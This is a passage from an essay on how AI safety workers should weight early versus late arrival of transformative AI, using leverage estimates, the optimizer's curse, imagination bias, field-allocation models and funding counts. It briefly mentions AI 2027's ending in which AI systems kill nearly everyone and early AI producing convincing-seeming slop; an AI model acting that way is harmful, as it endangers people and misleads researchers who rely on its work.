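He also warned against betting on one unlikely scheme. He knew of no outs, and thought playing to outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them. He distinguished "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must work for humanity to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thought it reasonable to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely.

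Working on one requirement for survival is reasonable as long as the person doing the work accounts for the chance that the others won't be met. Suppose survival has four independent requirements, each with a 30% chance of being met. Raising one of those chances to 40% increases the chance of survival from 0.81% to 1.08%, a gain of 0.27 percentage points. Someone who took the other three for granted would estimate a gain of 10 points, about 37 times the actual gain.

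Commenters objected that a Magic player can know what is in her deck, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways AI could go well. Suppose a player has 40 cards left, and drawing either of two of them now would win the game if she has used all her resources to prepare for it. She goes all in on that 5% chance because she thinks careful play would win only 3% of the time. But her 3% estimate counts only the ways to recover that she could think of. If her opponent makes mistakes or draws badly more often than she expects, careful play might win 8% of the time, in which case going all in lowers her chance of winning by 3 percentage points.

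The commenters feared that people would make the same mistake with AI. Someone who believes that buying time is the only out may consider very destructive ways of buying it. Those plans look rational only if she assumes that nobody else has found or will find a better approach, and she may never notice that assumption. One commenter imagined 100 people playing to their own outs and working at cross-purposes. Another pointed out that doing great damage is easier than solving the problem, so the harm done by a few readers could outweigh the useful work of many. Ladish thought the concern was legitimate but said that people inclined to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

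The missing-outs objection is strongest when a plan uses up things that would help in many situations, such as money, trust or the freedom to change course. It matters less when preparing for an out uses little of these. It also applies more to lists of solutions than to lists of scenarios. For example, a planner who considers both the case where transformative AI arrives by 2030 and the case where it doesn't has covered every scenario, but she can still miss ways of helping in each and so misjudge her leverage.

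An August 2026 *FAQ* on reprogenetics, the genetic engineering of future children, discusses outs but also takes their probabilities into account. It expresses the hope that more intelligent people could solve alignment or find another way to prevent disaster, but says the project is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years. Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already, and that the project would save the world in 40 years instead of 50. The project then helps if AGI would have arrived between years 40 and 50, which has a probability of 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. With a 10% yearly chance, the benefit is still about 1 percentage point, but with 20% it is only about 0.01 points.

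The calculation covers every arrival date, but it assumes that AGI would be fatal, that the project gains ten years and that the new generation succeeds. If the last two assumptions each have a 30% chance of being true, the 5 points fall to 0.45. The project might still be worthwhile, but anyone comparing it with other work should use the smaller figure.

### How weighting turns into assuming

A planner can begin with correct weights and still end up treating an unlikely scenario as almost certain. One way is to reuse a planning weight as if it were a belief. The planner in the first example put 60% of her weight on early arrival, although she thought it only 20% likely. Suppose she learns nothing new about AI but starts her next decision from 60%. If she again multiplies the odds by six to account for her extra leverage if AI arrives early, early arrival gets 90% of the weight, and after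 a third round it gets 98%.

The error also makes a planner likely to miss evidence against her plan. If new evidence halves the probability of early arrival to 10%, its correct weight falls to 40%, and later arrival should now get more of her attention than early arrival. A planner whose weight on early arrival has drifted to 98% would hardly notice the change. To avoid this, she has to start each decision from her actual forecast and apply leverage once.

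Plans can also drift without any explicit calculation. Someone who spends years preparing for one scenario learns which projects would help there and stops looking for projects that would help in others, so her estimates of leverage in those other scenarios become less reliable. High stakes also make a plan harder to abandon. One commenter described a person who decides early in life to build a time machine because its value would be immense. As evidence against time travel accumulates, the value of success stays as large as ever, and he keeps citing it to justify carrying on. The commenter thought he should have lowered his ambitions as the evidence came in, and perhaps invented a flying car instead.

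## Whether leverage can be estimated without inflating a favoured scenario

Leverage estimates are so imprecise that a planner could probably find one to support whatever she already wanted to do. The guesses Cotton-Barratt collected gave answers from about 0.12 to 150, and Levin had little confidence in the multipliers he used in his post for Multiplier. A critic could say that such weights only express the planner's existing preference in numbers.

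Even an honest planner can give a scenario too much weight. She may do so because she picked the highest of several uncertain estimates, because she has spent a long time imagining the scenario, or because someone called it important and she took that to mean it was likely.

### Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose a planner has the same leverage in two scenarios but doesn't know it. She estimates her leverage in each, with independent lognormal errors. The errors have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, so about two thirds of her estimates fall between 0.32 and 3.2 times the true value. The five guesses about total work in Cotton-Barratt's table vary by about this much.

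She then favours the scenario with the higher estimate. The higher of two such errors is on average 0.56 standard deviations above zero, or 0.28 orders of magnitude, so she overstates her leverage there by a factor of about 1.9. (This is the geometric average. The ordinary average is about 3.1 because a few very large errors pull it up.) Her other estimate is too low by the same factor, so two scenarios with equal leverage look 3.7 times apart on average. One time in five, error alone makes leverage after early arrival look more than four times as high as after late arrival, which is enough to give the early scenario more weight than a late one that is four times as likely.

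Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest one tends to be too high, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to come first. The winning bid for an oil lease tends to be too high for the same reason. The overstatement grows with the number of options, as shown by Smith and Winkler's figures, which are given in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The last column converts these figures to the planner's scale.

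| Options with equal true value | Average overstatement of the winner, in standard deviations | As a factor, if the errors are half an order of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.9 |

An overestimate by a factor of 1.9 is enough to change a plan. If the early figures for the three invented projects in the first section were all 1.9 times too high, the expected impact of the mixed project would fall from 1.00 to about 0.72, the same as that of the slow build.

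Real differences in leverage weaken the effect, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in their simulation. When three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the average overstatement is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. On the planner's scale, this spacing means each scenario has about three times as much leverage as the next, and she would still overstate the winner's leverage by a factor of 1.9. If each scenario had ten times as much leverage as the next, the factor would fall to 1.3, and she would choose correctly 92% of the time.

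Errors that affect every scenario alike matter less. If someone overrates her own ability, she overrates her leverage in every scenario, and the comparison between scenarios is still right.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes people too optimistic about the option they choose but doesn't mean they chose badly. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best guess. But someone weighting scenarios by leverage also needs to know how large the leverage is, because an unlikely scenario deserves most of their attention only if leverage there is high enough. An inflated estimate can therefore mislead them even when they have ranked the scenarios correctly.

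The order can also be wrong if some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution. Half of the estimates had errors four times as large as the rest. One of these noisier estimates was the highest 93% of the time, and that charity was usually the wrong choice. Choosing the charity with the highest of the other estimates saved nearly twice as many lives.

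This doesn't obviously favour early arrival. If Greenblatt is right that early scenarios are easier to foresee, leverage estimates for late arrival are probably noisier, so the curse would exaggerate them more often.

Planners may also overestimate their leverage if AI arrives early, because people tend to think of more projects for a scenario they favour. Suppose every project has the same true leverage, and a planner compares the highest of ten estimates for early projects with the highest of two for late ones. Errors in her estimates would make the early scenario look about three times as good. She can avoid this by considering a similar number of projects for each scenario.

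### Imagining a scenario in detail

To estimate leverage in a scenario, a planner has to imagine it, and imagining an event tends to make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this before the 1976 US presidential election. He asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a college football team, the previous year's champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's win–loss record showed no such effect. Also asking students to explain the imagined event made no difference in either experiment.

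Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, call the bias robust and cite later experiments that found similar effects for elections, sport, social theories and people's own future performance. In one experiment, participants read psychiatric case histories and explained why a patient might later do something, such as join the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still came to think it more likely. In another, people who had explained a theory remained more confident in it a week later.

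In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested the effect of imagining the same event repeatedly. Thirty students each imagined 90 encounters that might happen to them within five years, built from people, places and objects they knew. The next day, they imagined half of these three more times. After a short break, they went through all 90 once more and rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5.

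| Kind of event | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times that day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The increase for neutral events was small enough to be chance. Repetition raised the ratings of emotional events only to the level of neutral ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the later ratings were less accurate. The students also rated plausibility, not probability. Still, a catastrophe caused by AI is an emotional subject, and people who work on it imagine it far more than four times.

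Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the earlier experiments and proposed that people explain or imagine something by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it fits the evidence. On this account, the assumption changes what evidence they look for and how they interpret it, at the expense of the alternatives. Koehler argued that any task that requires treating a hypothesis as true is enough to raise confidence in it, and estimating one's leverage in a scenario requires treating that scenario as true.

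Suppose that after a year of planning for early arrival, the planner in the first example has raised her probability of it from 20% to 30% without learning anything new about AI. She now needs only 2.3 times as much leverage in the early scenario, instead of four times, to give it most of her weight, and its share of her project's expected impact rises from 60% to 72%. Because her forecast itself has changed, she can't correct the error by going back to it, as she could if she had only mistaken a planning weight for a belief.

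The studies by Carroll and by Szpunar and Schacter tested students, and the size of the effect could be quite different in experienced forecasters. The effect could also favour any scenario, so someone who spent the year planning for 2045 would be just as susceptible to it.

Imagining a second outcome seems to reduce bias towards the first. In Hirt and Markman's three experiments, people who explained two possible outcomes made less biased predictions than people who explained one. The second outcome had to be plausible, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first. So a planner who has written a detailed story about early arrival should also write one about late arrival, carefully enough that she finds it plausible.

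### When a scenario is heard as a forecast

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence, in April 2025. In the story, automated AI research leads to superintelligence in 2027. In the ending the authors thought more likely, AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that 2027 was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in 2024. The year was therefore not chosen simply because it mattered most. By publication his median was somewhat later, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post by a co-author, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

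Many readers took the date literally. Ord writes in his Forethought essay that many media outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction, though its authors had intended it as an important illustration. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) called the predictions way off, and its author pictured himself gloating at Christmas 2027.

Lifland says the team chose a story partly because it feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. They also filled it with details they knew were unlikely, such as one specific set of goals for the AI systems, to which he recalls assigning a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%. Each such detail makes the story less probable, though it may make it easier to imagine. They wrote a second, happier ending partly so that readers wouldn't think they were more confident than they were. That resembles Hirt and Markman's remedy, but both endings branch off after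 AI has started to automate research in 2027, so a reader who works through both has still imagined only one date for that.

A newcomer who mistakes someone's planning weight for a forecast and then adjusts it for leverage counts the leverage twice, even though neither of them has made an arithmetic error.

Ord fears that naming a year also makes people more likely to dismiss the warnings if AI comes late. Academics may mean a median when they name a year, but he thinks most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. If the event had a 20% chance of happening by then, there is an 80% chance that those who named the year will lose some credibility, and they will lose it in the scenarios where they still have work to do.

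In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project checked its own scenario, *AI 2027*, against events. It put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%.

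The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the overall figure gives each category equal weight. The median over individual predictions would have been a more favourable 84%. At 65% of the original pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

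The group's timelines lengthened during 2025, but by November 2026 its forecasters again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The predicted year may therefore prove more accurate than the grading suggested.

Planners can't check a leverage estimate against outcomes the way they can check a forecast. They can compare a predicted benchmark score with the real one, but they can't observe how much a project would have reduced risk in a scenario that didn't happen. Even in the scenario that does happen, they won't know how things would have gone without the project, so a planner who overstates her leverage may never find out.

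### Keeping probability and leverage apart

The simplest precaution is to publish a scenario's probability separately from the leverage one would have in it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave about a 6% chance that powerful AI, as the post defined it, would exist by early 2027. A planner who accepted that figure would need almost 16 times as much leverage in that scenario as elsewhere for it to get most of her weight. Because the 6% isn't already adjusted for importance, she can apply her own adjustment.

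However, this does little to help people who only hear the headline. *AI 2027* had a panel of numerical forecasts beside the story and longer supplements supporting it, but journalists still reported a single date.

It also helps if one person estimates a scenario's probability and another estimates its leverage. Estimating leverage requires imagining the scenario at length, so the person who does it is poorly placed to judge how likely the scenario is. Splitting the work also prevents someone who wants a particular conclusion from adjusting both numbers to reach it.

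Averaging several people's estimates also reduces the optimizer's curse. If five people independently estimate leverage in each of the two equal scenarios and the planner averages the logarithms of their estimates, the overstatement falls from 1.9 to 1.3. But people in the same field read the same arguments. If half the variance in their errors about each scenario is common to all five, the overstatement falls only to about 1.7, and adding a sixth person who has read the same arguments would hardly reduce it further.

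### Shrinking the multipliers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that it is a mistake to give money based purely on an explicit formula full of rough guesses. He argued that donors should combine the result with a *prior*, which is how good they would expect such an option to be before examining it. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the answer should stay to the prior.

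Smith and Winkler's version can be adapted to leverage. Suppose the planner's prior is that leverage is probably about equal in two scenarios, so the ratio between them is centred on one. If both the true ratios and her errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, she should raise her estimated ratio to the power

α = 1 / (1 + (e/t)²)

where *e* is the typical size of her errors and *t* is the typical size of real differences, both in orders of magnitude.

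| Estimated leverage ratio | Errors half as large as real differences (α = 0.8) | Equally large (α = 0.5) | Twice as large (α = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

The planner in the first example estimated that her efforts would have six times as much leverage after early arrival. The ratio had to exceed four for early arrival to get more than half her weight. Allowing for small errors in her estimates lowers the ratio to 4.2, which gives early arrival 51%. If her errors are as large as the real differences, the ratio drops to 2.4 and early arrival gets 38%.

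In titotal's simulation, the correction worked almost perfectly because titotal had set the size of the errors and of the real differences. A planner knows neither, since she can't look up the true leverage of past projects, and her errors may be correlated or have fat tails. If she has already cut her estimate after checking it carefully, shrinking it again could make it too low. titotal warns that a badly chosen correction might do more harm than good. GiveWell has better evidence than someone planning for AI scenarios and still makes no explicit correction for the curse, though it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the estimate depends so heavily on a single experiment.

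People also disagree about the prior. A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) was unsure which prior anyone should use in such cases. Centring the ratio on one isn't neutral if there is a good general reason to expect a difference. Diminishing returns to a neglected problem may be such a reason. A planner who believes it could centre her prior on two or three and shrink her estimate towards that instead. Her preference could then influence the prior, although other people could at least see the prior and object.

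The same problem arises when people compare scenarios without numbers. Coverage Critic (2019) notes that even an informal comparison of funding opportunities involves uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimisation. Someone who picks the scenario that feels most important is still choosing the highest of several noisy estimates, and without numbers nobody else can shrink those estimates to correct for the noise.

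### Testing whether the decision survives

Nobody knows the right amount of shrinkage, so a planner can try several amounts and see whether her decision changes. Levin's advice to skip the master's degree holds at every amount tried. His multiplier of 3 for the years before 2029 falls to about 1.25 in the column with the most shrinkage, still just above the 1.2 at which the advice would reverse.

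Concentrating on those years does much worse. If his multipliers of 3 and 1/3 move toward 1 by the middle amount, to 1.7 and 0.6, the period before 2029 gets about 28% of the adjusted importance, barely more than the 27% for 2029–2032. MacAskill and Taylor's ranking of dates is also fragile, since they said they could have put 2027 first on another day.

A conclusion can pass the test and still be wrong, because the test only covers the errors that the planner thought to vary. If she has left out a cost or a whole type of project, shrinking a multiplier won't reveal the omission.

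### Equal leverage is also an estimate

Weighting scenarios by probability alone, as a critic may suggest, amounts to assuming that leverage is exactly the same in every scenario. In the first example, this would give early arrival 20% of the weight, which is right only if the leverage ratio is one.

The guesses collected by Cotton-Barratt suggest that one is a low figure for the ratio of leverage under early arrival to leverage under late arrival. In his first model, the ratio is 0.7 with the least favourable guesses about relevance and total work, and 90 with the most favourable. In his second model, the guesses run from 1 to 10. The guesses came from researchers at one institute in 2015, who may well have shared the same mistakes, and the periods compared were longer than those people argue about now. Even so, a ratio of one is at or near the bottom of both ranges, so anyone who assumes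 it needs an argument for it.

The looseness of the estimates is therefore a reason to move them towards equality, and further when the evidence is worse, but not all the way. It counts most against plans that need a very large multiplier. Someone who gives early arrival a 40% chance needs only 1.5 times as much leverage there for it to get most of her weight, and an estimate of 3 would still exceed 1.5 after the middle amount of shrinkage. If she gave it a 6% chance, she would need a multiplier of 16 after the same shrinkage, which requires an initial estimate of about 250.

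## What happens when many people use the same weights

In most of the earlier examples, one planner chose a project while everyone else's work stayed the same. But leverage is the difference one more contribution makes, so it falls as other people start working on the same scenario. A multiplier that is right for the first person to switch may be far too high for the fiftieth, and people who read the same arguments tend to switch at about the same time.

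### A field of 100 people

Suppose that 100 people work on AI safety, and each prepares for either early or late arrival of advanced AI. Early arrival has a probability of 0.3 and late arrival 0.7. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the work on a scenario adds a fixed amount of value if that scenario happens. Call that amount the stakes, and suppose it is 2 for early arrival and 1 for late arrival. If *x* people prepare for early arrival, the field's expected impact is proportional to

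0.3 × 2 × ln(x) + 0.7 × 1 × ln(100 − x)

plus a constant. One more person adds about 0.6/x by preparing for early arrival and 0.7/(100 − x) by preparing for late arrival. The field does best when these are equal, with about 46 people on early arrival and 54 on late.

| Current split, early to late | Value of one more person on early arrival | Value of one more person on late arrival | Better choice for the next person |
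| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 to 80 | 0.030 | 0.009 | Early, by a factor of 3.4 |
| 46 to 54 | 0.013 | 0.013 | Equal |
| 80 to 20 | 0.0075 | 0.035 | Late, by a factor of 4.7 |

The probabilities and stakes are the same in every row, but the advice in the top row is the opposite of that in the bottom row. Two people who argue about whether to prepare for early arrival may therefore have the same views about AI and differ only on what their colleagues are doing.

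A bad split wastes some effort. If 20 of the 100 people work on early arrival and 80 on late arrival, they achieve as much as 84 people would with the ideal split, and if 80 work on early arrival and 20 on late, they achieve as much as 76 would.

To fix the 20 to 80 split, 26 people should switch from late to early arrival. The first does 3.4 times as much good as before, and the last does barely more than before. If 40 switched, the next person would do 1.75 times as much good on late arrival as on early arrival. Dividing people in proportion to probability times *current* leverage would also go wrong. At 20 to 80, that rule would assign 77% of them to early arrival. Once they had moved, it would assign only 20%, and the field would swing between the two for as long as it followed the rule. The ideal shares come from probability times stakes, which don't change when people move.

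People can get close to the ideal without a central plan. If each of the 100 chose to work on early arrival with 46% probability, the number doing so would usually be within 10 of the target. But this works only if they agree on the target and are equally good at both kinds of work.

The example also leaves out people who will join the field later. If they will do as much work on late arrival as 40 of the present 100 workers, the ideal split of the present field becomes 65 people preparing for early arrival and 35 for late arrival. This is the original neglectedness argument for early arrival, but it now applies only until 65 people are preparing for it. After that, the next person should prepare for late arrival, even after accounting for everyone who will join.

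### What anyone knows about the actual split

In his Forethought essay, Ord says people in AI safety already hedge strongly against AI arriving early. He suspects, but isn't sure, that they have passed the ideal split and are now betting on early arrival. His evidence is that he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones. This is weak evidence, since people may plead most for the work that nobody is doing.

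Michael Dickens reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a review of AI safety work for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. According to its summary, much current work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, although forecasts give it a 25–75% chance of arriving within five to ten. He thinks the field spends too much on research and too little on getting governments to adopt its results. Quick estimates in the summary put funding for implementing safety policies at less than a tenth of funding for research. The review took three months, and Dickens says he spent only an hour on some topics that could have filled a dissertation.

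A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Forethought essay made a similar complaint, saying they had seen almost no research reports that asked how to solve problems other than alignment if AI came soon.

Ord and Dickens could both be right, because Ord describes what people say they are preparing for, while Dickens describes what they work on. A researcher may expect AI in three years and still write papers that will take ten years to influence policy. Levin was unsure whether the field's current division of effort needed to change much.

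Staff counts don't settle whether the AI safety field leans towards scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that in September 2025 about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. It counted 100 staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems and 8 at those working on agent foundations, a mathematical study of how goal-directed systems behave. Evaluations are useful now, while agent foundations usually needs many years to be useful, so the difference is some evidence of a lean towards early arrival. But most of the technical staff are in categories such as interpretability or miscellaneous research, which could help at almost any arrival date.

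The counts are rough. The list of technical organisations includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Commenters said the method misses many academics and people at organisations that don't call themselves AI safety groups, and that it probably overcounts the relevant staff at some broad research centres. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gave an even vaguer estimate, that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

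Money is no easier to sort. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders and what they expect to give. Its rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These sums are approximate because the bulletin calls many of its figures best guesses and some money appears in two rows. The largest entry is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving plans to spend on catastrophic risks in general.

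A few of the funders' descriptions suggest a time horizon. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which expects to give $40 million in 2026, looks for urgent gaps to fill. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to give $100 million, builds AI safety capacity in Europe and in Asia, including China. MacAskill and Taylor think work in China is useful mainly if AI comes later. Most of the money is in funds that could support work suited to AI coming either sooner or later.

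No one seems to have published a count of the people or money devoted to work meant for each possible AI arrival date. A useful survey would ask researchers how much of their project's value would disappear if transformative AI came in two years, and how much if it came in fifteen. Asking for their timelines wouldn't be enough, for the same reason that Ord and Dickens can both be right.

Even a perfect count would leave some disagreement. With the stakes in the 100-person example, someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance would want 33 people preparing for it, and someone who gives it 50% would want 67. If the field were evenly divided, the first would want more people preparing for late arrival and the second would want more preparing for early arrival. Ord and Greenblatt give these chances for arrival within five years, though for different milestones.

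Without a count, a planner has to average over the possible splits. If she thinks 20 to 80 and 80 to 20 are equally likely, one more person does about 1.2 times as much good on late arrival, on average. That is much smaller than the factors of 3.4 and 4.7 she would act on if she knew the split, and her own abilities will often matter more than this difference.

### Whether early arrival is still neglected

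The idea that powerful AI might come soon is far better known than it was when Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2015. In his Forethought essay, Ord counts Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the most prominent supporters of very short timelines, and says that a vast number of people heard about *AI 2027*. Early arrival is therefore hardly a neglected *topic*, though Ord still wants governments, civil society and academics to do more to hedge against it. (Whether public warnings also change the pace of AI is a separate matter.)

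But attention reduces a researcher's leverage only when it leads someone else to do work that would replace hers. Public concern doesn't always lead to laws. Dickens wrote that AI regulation was popular with the American public but unpopular in Congress and the Trump administration. Companies' promises may not lead to much work either, since he says companies have edited their safety policies to remove requirements they had failed to meet.

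Attention can even raise leverage. Suppose a draft law on AI safety used to have a 1% chance of being adopted and now has a 10% chance because legislators are worried. If five times as many people write such drafts and share the opportunity equally, each person's chance of having a draft adopted has still doubled. Dickens wanted more people to write safety legislation and explain it to policymakers, and cited an estimate that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. If such people are still scarce, more political interest makes their skills more valuable for now.

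Money is becoming less scarce, but turning it into work takes time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on existential risk from AI, closed its main 2026 round to applicants on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, according to Manifund. An applicant who expected transformative AI within two years would have spent about a fifth of that time waiting for a decision. The fund had estimated that it would recommend $14–28 million but recommended about $63 million, so a lack of money didn't cause the delay. Other funders are faster, and some make small grants between rounds.

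Staff numbers have probably grown more slowly than funding. The technical field had been growing by 21% a year, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, while the bulletin's figure for expected funding more than tripled between 2025 and 2026. This fits MacAskill and Taylor's expectation that skilled people will be scarcer than money if AI comes early. So a donor has less reason than an experienced researcher to treat early arrival as neglected.

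The number of newcomers needed to remove the advantage of working on early arrival depends on how the field is already split. In the 100-person example, if 20 people work on early arrival and 80 on late arrival, newcomers would have to raise the number on early arrival to about 69 before the next person could do as much good on late arrival. If the field were already at the ideal split, the first few newcomers to early arrival would be enough to make late arrival the better choice for the next person.

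### Work that people can leave until later

Future people and future AI systems might also do the work instead. *Which questions can't we punt?* argues that researchers who study AI strategy should leave many questions about very advanced AI for later. AI will at some point multiply the capacity for this research, and the paper's rough guess is that capacity will reach 100 times today's level in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. Research done now could then be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps before that point or makes the AI help arrive sooner or work better.

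They would start by assuming that a question about a late stage can wait unless there is a specific reason for urgency. They think designing laws for living alongside superintelligence can wait, as can deciding who gets which galaxies. They consider it urgent to work out which of society's checks and balances will fail as AI spreads, because people need to repair them beforehand. They also consider it urgent to make sure that early AI systems help with research instead of "burying us in convincing-seeming slop".

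This advice is about stages of the AI transition, and it applies whether AI comes early or late. It favours work on problems people will face before AI can do most of the research. If AI comes late, those could include problems well into the 2030s.

The discount for questions that can wait depends mainly on how likely the AI help is to come in time and be trustworthy. Suppose that people will otherwise put 10 researcher-years into a question before they need the answer, and that AI will add the equivalent of 1,000 more. With logarithmic returns, a researcher-year done now is worth about 1% of what it would be without the AI. If there is a 20% chance that the help comes too late or is unreliable, its value rises to about 21%, roughly 20 times as much.

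That doubt is probably greater if AI arrives early, because faster progress after automation would leave less time to use AI systems for safety research before they become dangerous. So a planner preparing for early arrival has less reason to leave alignment questions to AI than one who expects AI to improve slowly. *Which questions can't we punt?* assumes some continuity in AI progress, but says that working directly on superintelligence now would be reasonable on some views of the future.

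Everyone following the same advice is a problem here too. If all the researchers in a field postpone a question, nobody does the small amount of early work that would show whether it can safely wait. The paper recommends doing a little early work even on questions that people should probably postpone. It also makes an exception to postponement for developing new concepts, because AI may learn to do research within an existing framework before it can invent a good one. Some theoretical questions may also need many years of step-by-step work.

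### Whether work for one scenario helps in the other

In the 100-person example, each person's work helped in only one scenario. Greenblatt thinks that work aimed at early arrival usually also helps if AI comes late, and that work aimed at late arrival less often helps if AI comes early. If he is right, the ideal split changes a lot. The table shows the best number of people to assign to early arrival, assuming that each of them also does some fraction of the work of a person assigned to late arrival, and that people assigned to late arrival contribute nothing to early arrival.

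| Effect of each early worker on late arrival, compared with a late worker | Best number on early arrival, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Does a quarter as much harm as a late worker does good | 37 |
| None | 46 |
| A quarter as much good | 62 |
| Half as much good | 92 |

If work for early arrival did half as much good in the late scenario, a field with 80 people on that work would still have too few. But if work for late arrival also did half as much good in the early scenario, the best number of people on early arrival would fall to 38. The case for moving more people to early arrival therefore depends on that work keeping more of its value in the late scenario than late-arrival work keeps in the early one.

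MacAskill and Taylor partly agree with Greenblatt. Their Forethought note says that work on early arrival builds a research community that could turn to other problems if AI came later. They add that putting off all the work for late arrival has a drawback, because a community that switches to it in 2032 may find that it should have started some projects in 2027. Early work transfers best when it produces publicly useful techniques and trained researchers.

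A reader of the Forethought essay on LessWrong doubted that work on early arrival does so little harm. The reader said that Anthropic and others use the idea that AI may come soon to justify building more powerful systems, supposedly to make them safe. Another reader replied that AI companies exist to build such systems and would do so regardless of the justification. The first reader answered that the argument also influences people who fund or support those companies because they want to reduce risk. Neither offered evidence of how large the effect is. If it is large, it belongs in the top row of the table, at least for work inside those companies.

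### One person, one period

To keep a whole field from making the same bet, Ord proposes that individuals specialise while the field covers every plausible period. One person can work entirely on early arrival or late arrival, provided that enough others work on the rest.

Specialising spreads the risk and also increases the total work done. Suppose one person can do three units of work on early-arrival scenarios or one on late-arrival scenarios, and another can do the reverse. If both divide their time equally, they produce two units of each. If each does what she is better at, they produce three of each. A former government official who can advise ministers this month and a student who could become a leading researcher in 2036 shouldn't follow the same plan, even if they have the same timelines and use the same weights.

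When the field is close to the ideal split, one more person is worth about the same on either side, so people should choose the side they are better at. Otherwise, they should weigh their skill against the imbalance. At 20 to 80, one more person is worth 3.4 times as much on early arrival as on late arrival. Someone who is twice as good at late work as at early work should therefore still move to early arrival, while someone who is four times as good at late work should stay.

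The plan works only if somebody keeps track of the whole field, and Ord asks funders, career advisers and people who build the movement to do so. Coefficient Giving is in an unusually strong position to help, since it accounts for about 72% of the 2025 money in Manifund's table and 54% of what the listed funders expect to give in 2026. It could correct a lopsided split between scenarios faster than hundreds of people guessing at each other's plans. But if its estimate of the stakes were wrong, much of the field would move in the wrong direction at once, and a researcher who disagreed might struggle to find money for the scenario that everyone else had left.

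## Whether acting on a scenario makes it more likely

Most of the calculations so far assume that a planner's work can change what happens in a scenario but not how likely the scenario is. That assumption is reasonable for someone who tests AI systems for hidden faults, but less so for someone who founds an AI company because they expect others to build the technology soon anyway, or who tells a government that it is in a race. If preparing for early arrival also makes AI arrive earlier, the preparation loses some of its value and may do more harm than good.

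### Adding the missing term

The expected-impact formula assumes that an action leaves every scenario's probability alone. To drop that assumption, let *Δp(a, s)* be the change that action *a* makes to the probability of scenario *s*, and let *U(a, s)* be the value of the outcome in that scenario if the planner takes the action. Then

EI(a) = Σ p(s) × Δ(a, s) + Σ Δp(a, s) × U(a, s)

where *p(s)* is still the probability without the action. The first sum is the old formula. The second is the value of moving probability between scenarios. The changes in probability add up to zero, so what matters is how much worse the scenarios that gain probability are than those that lose it.

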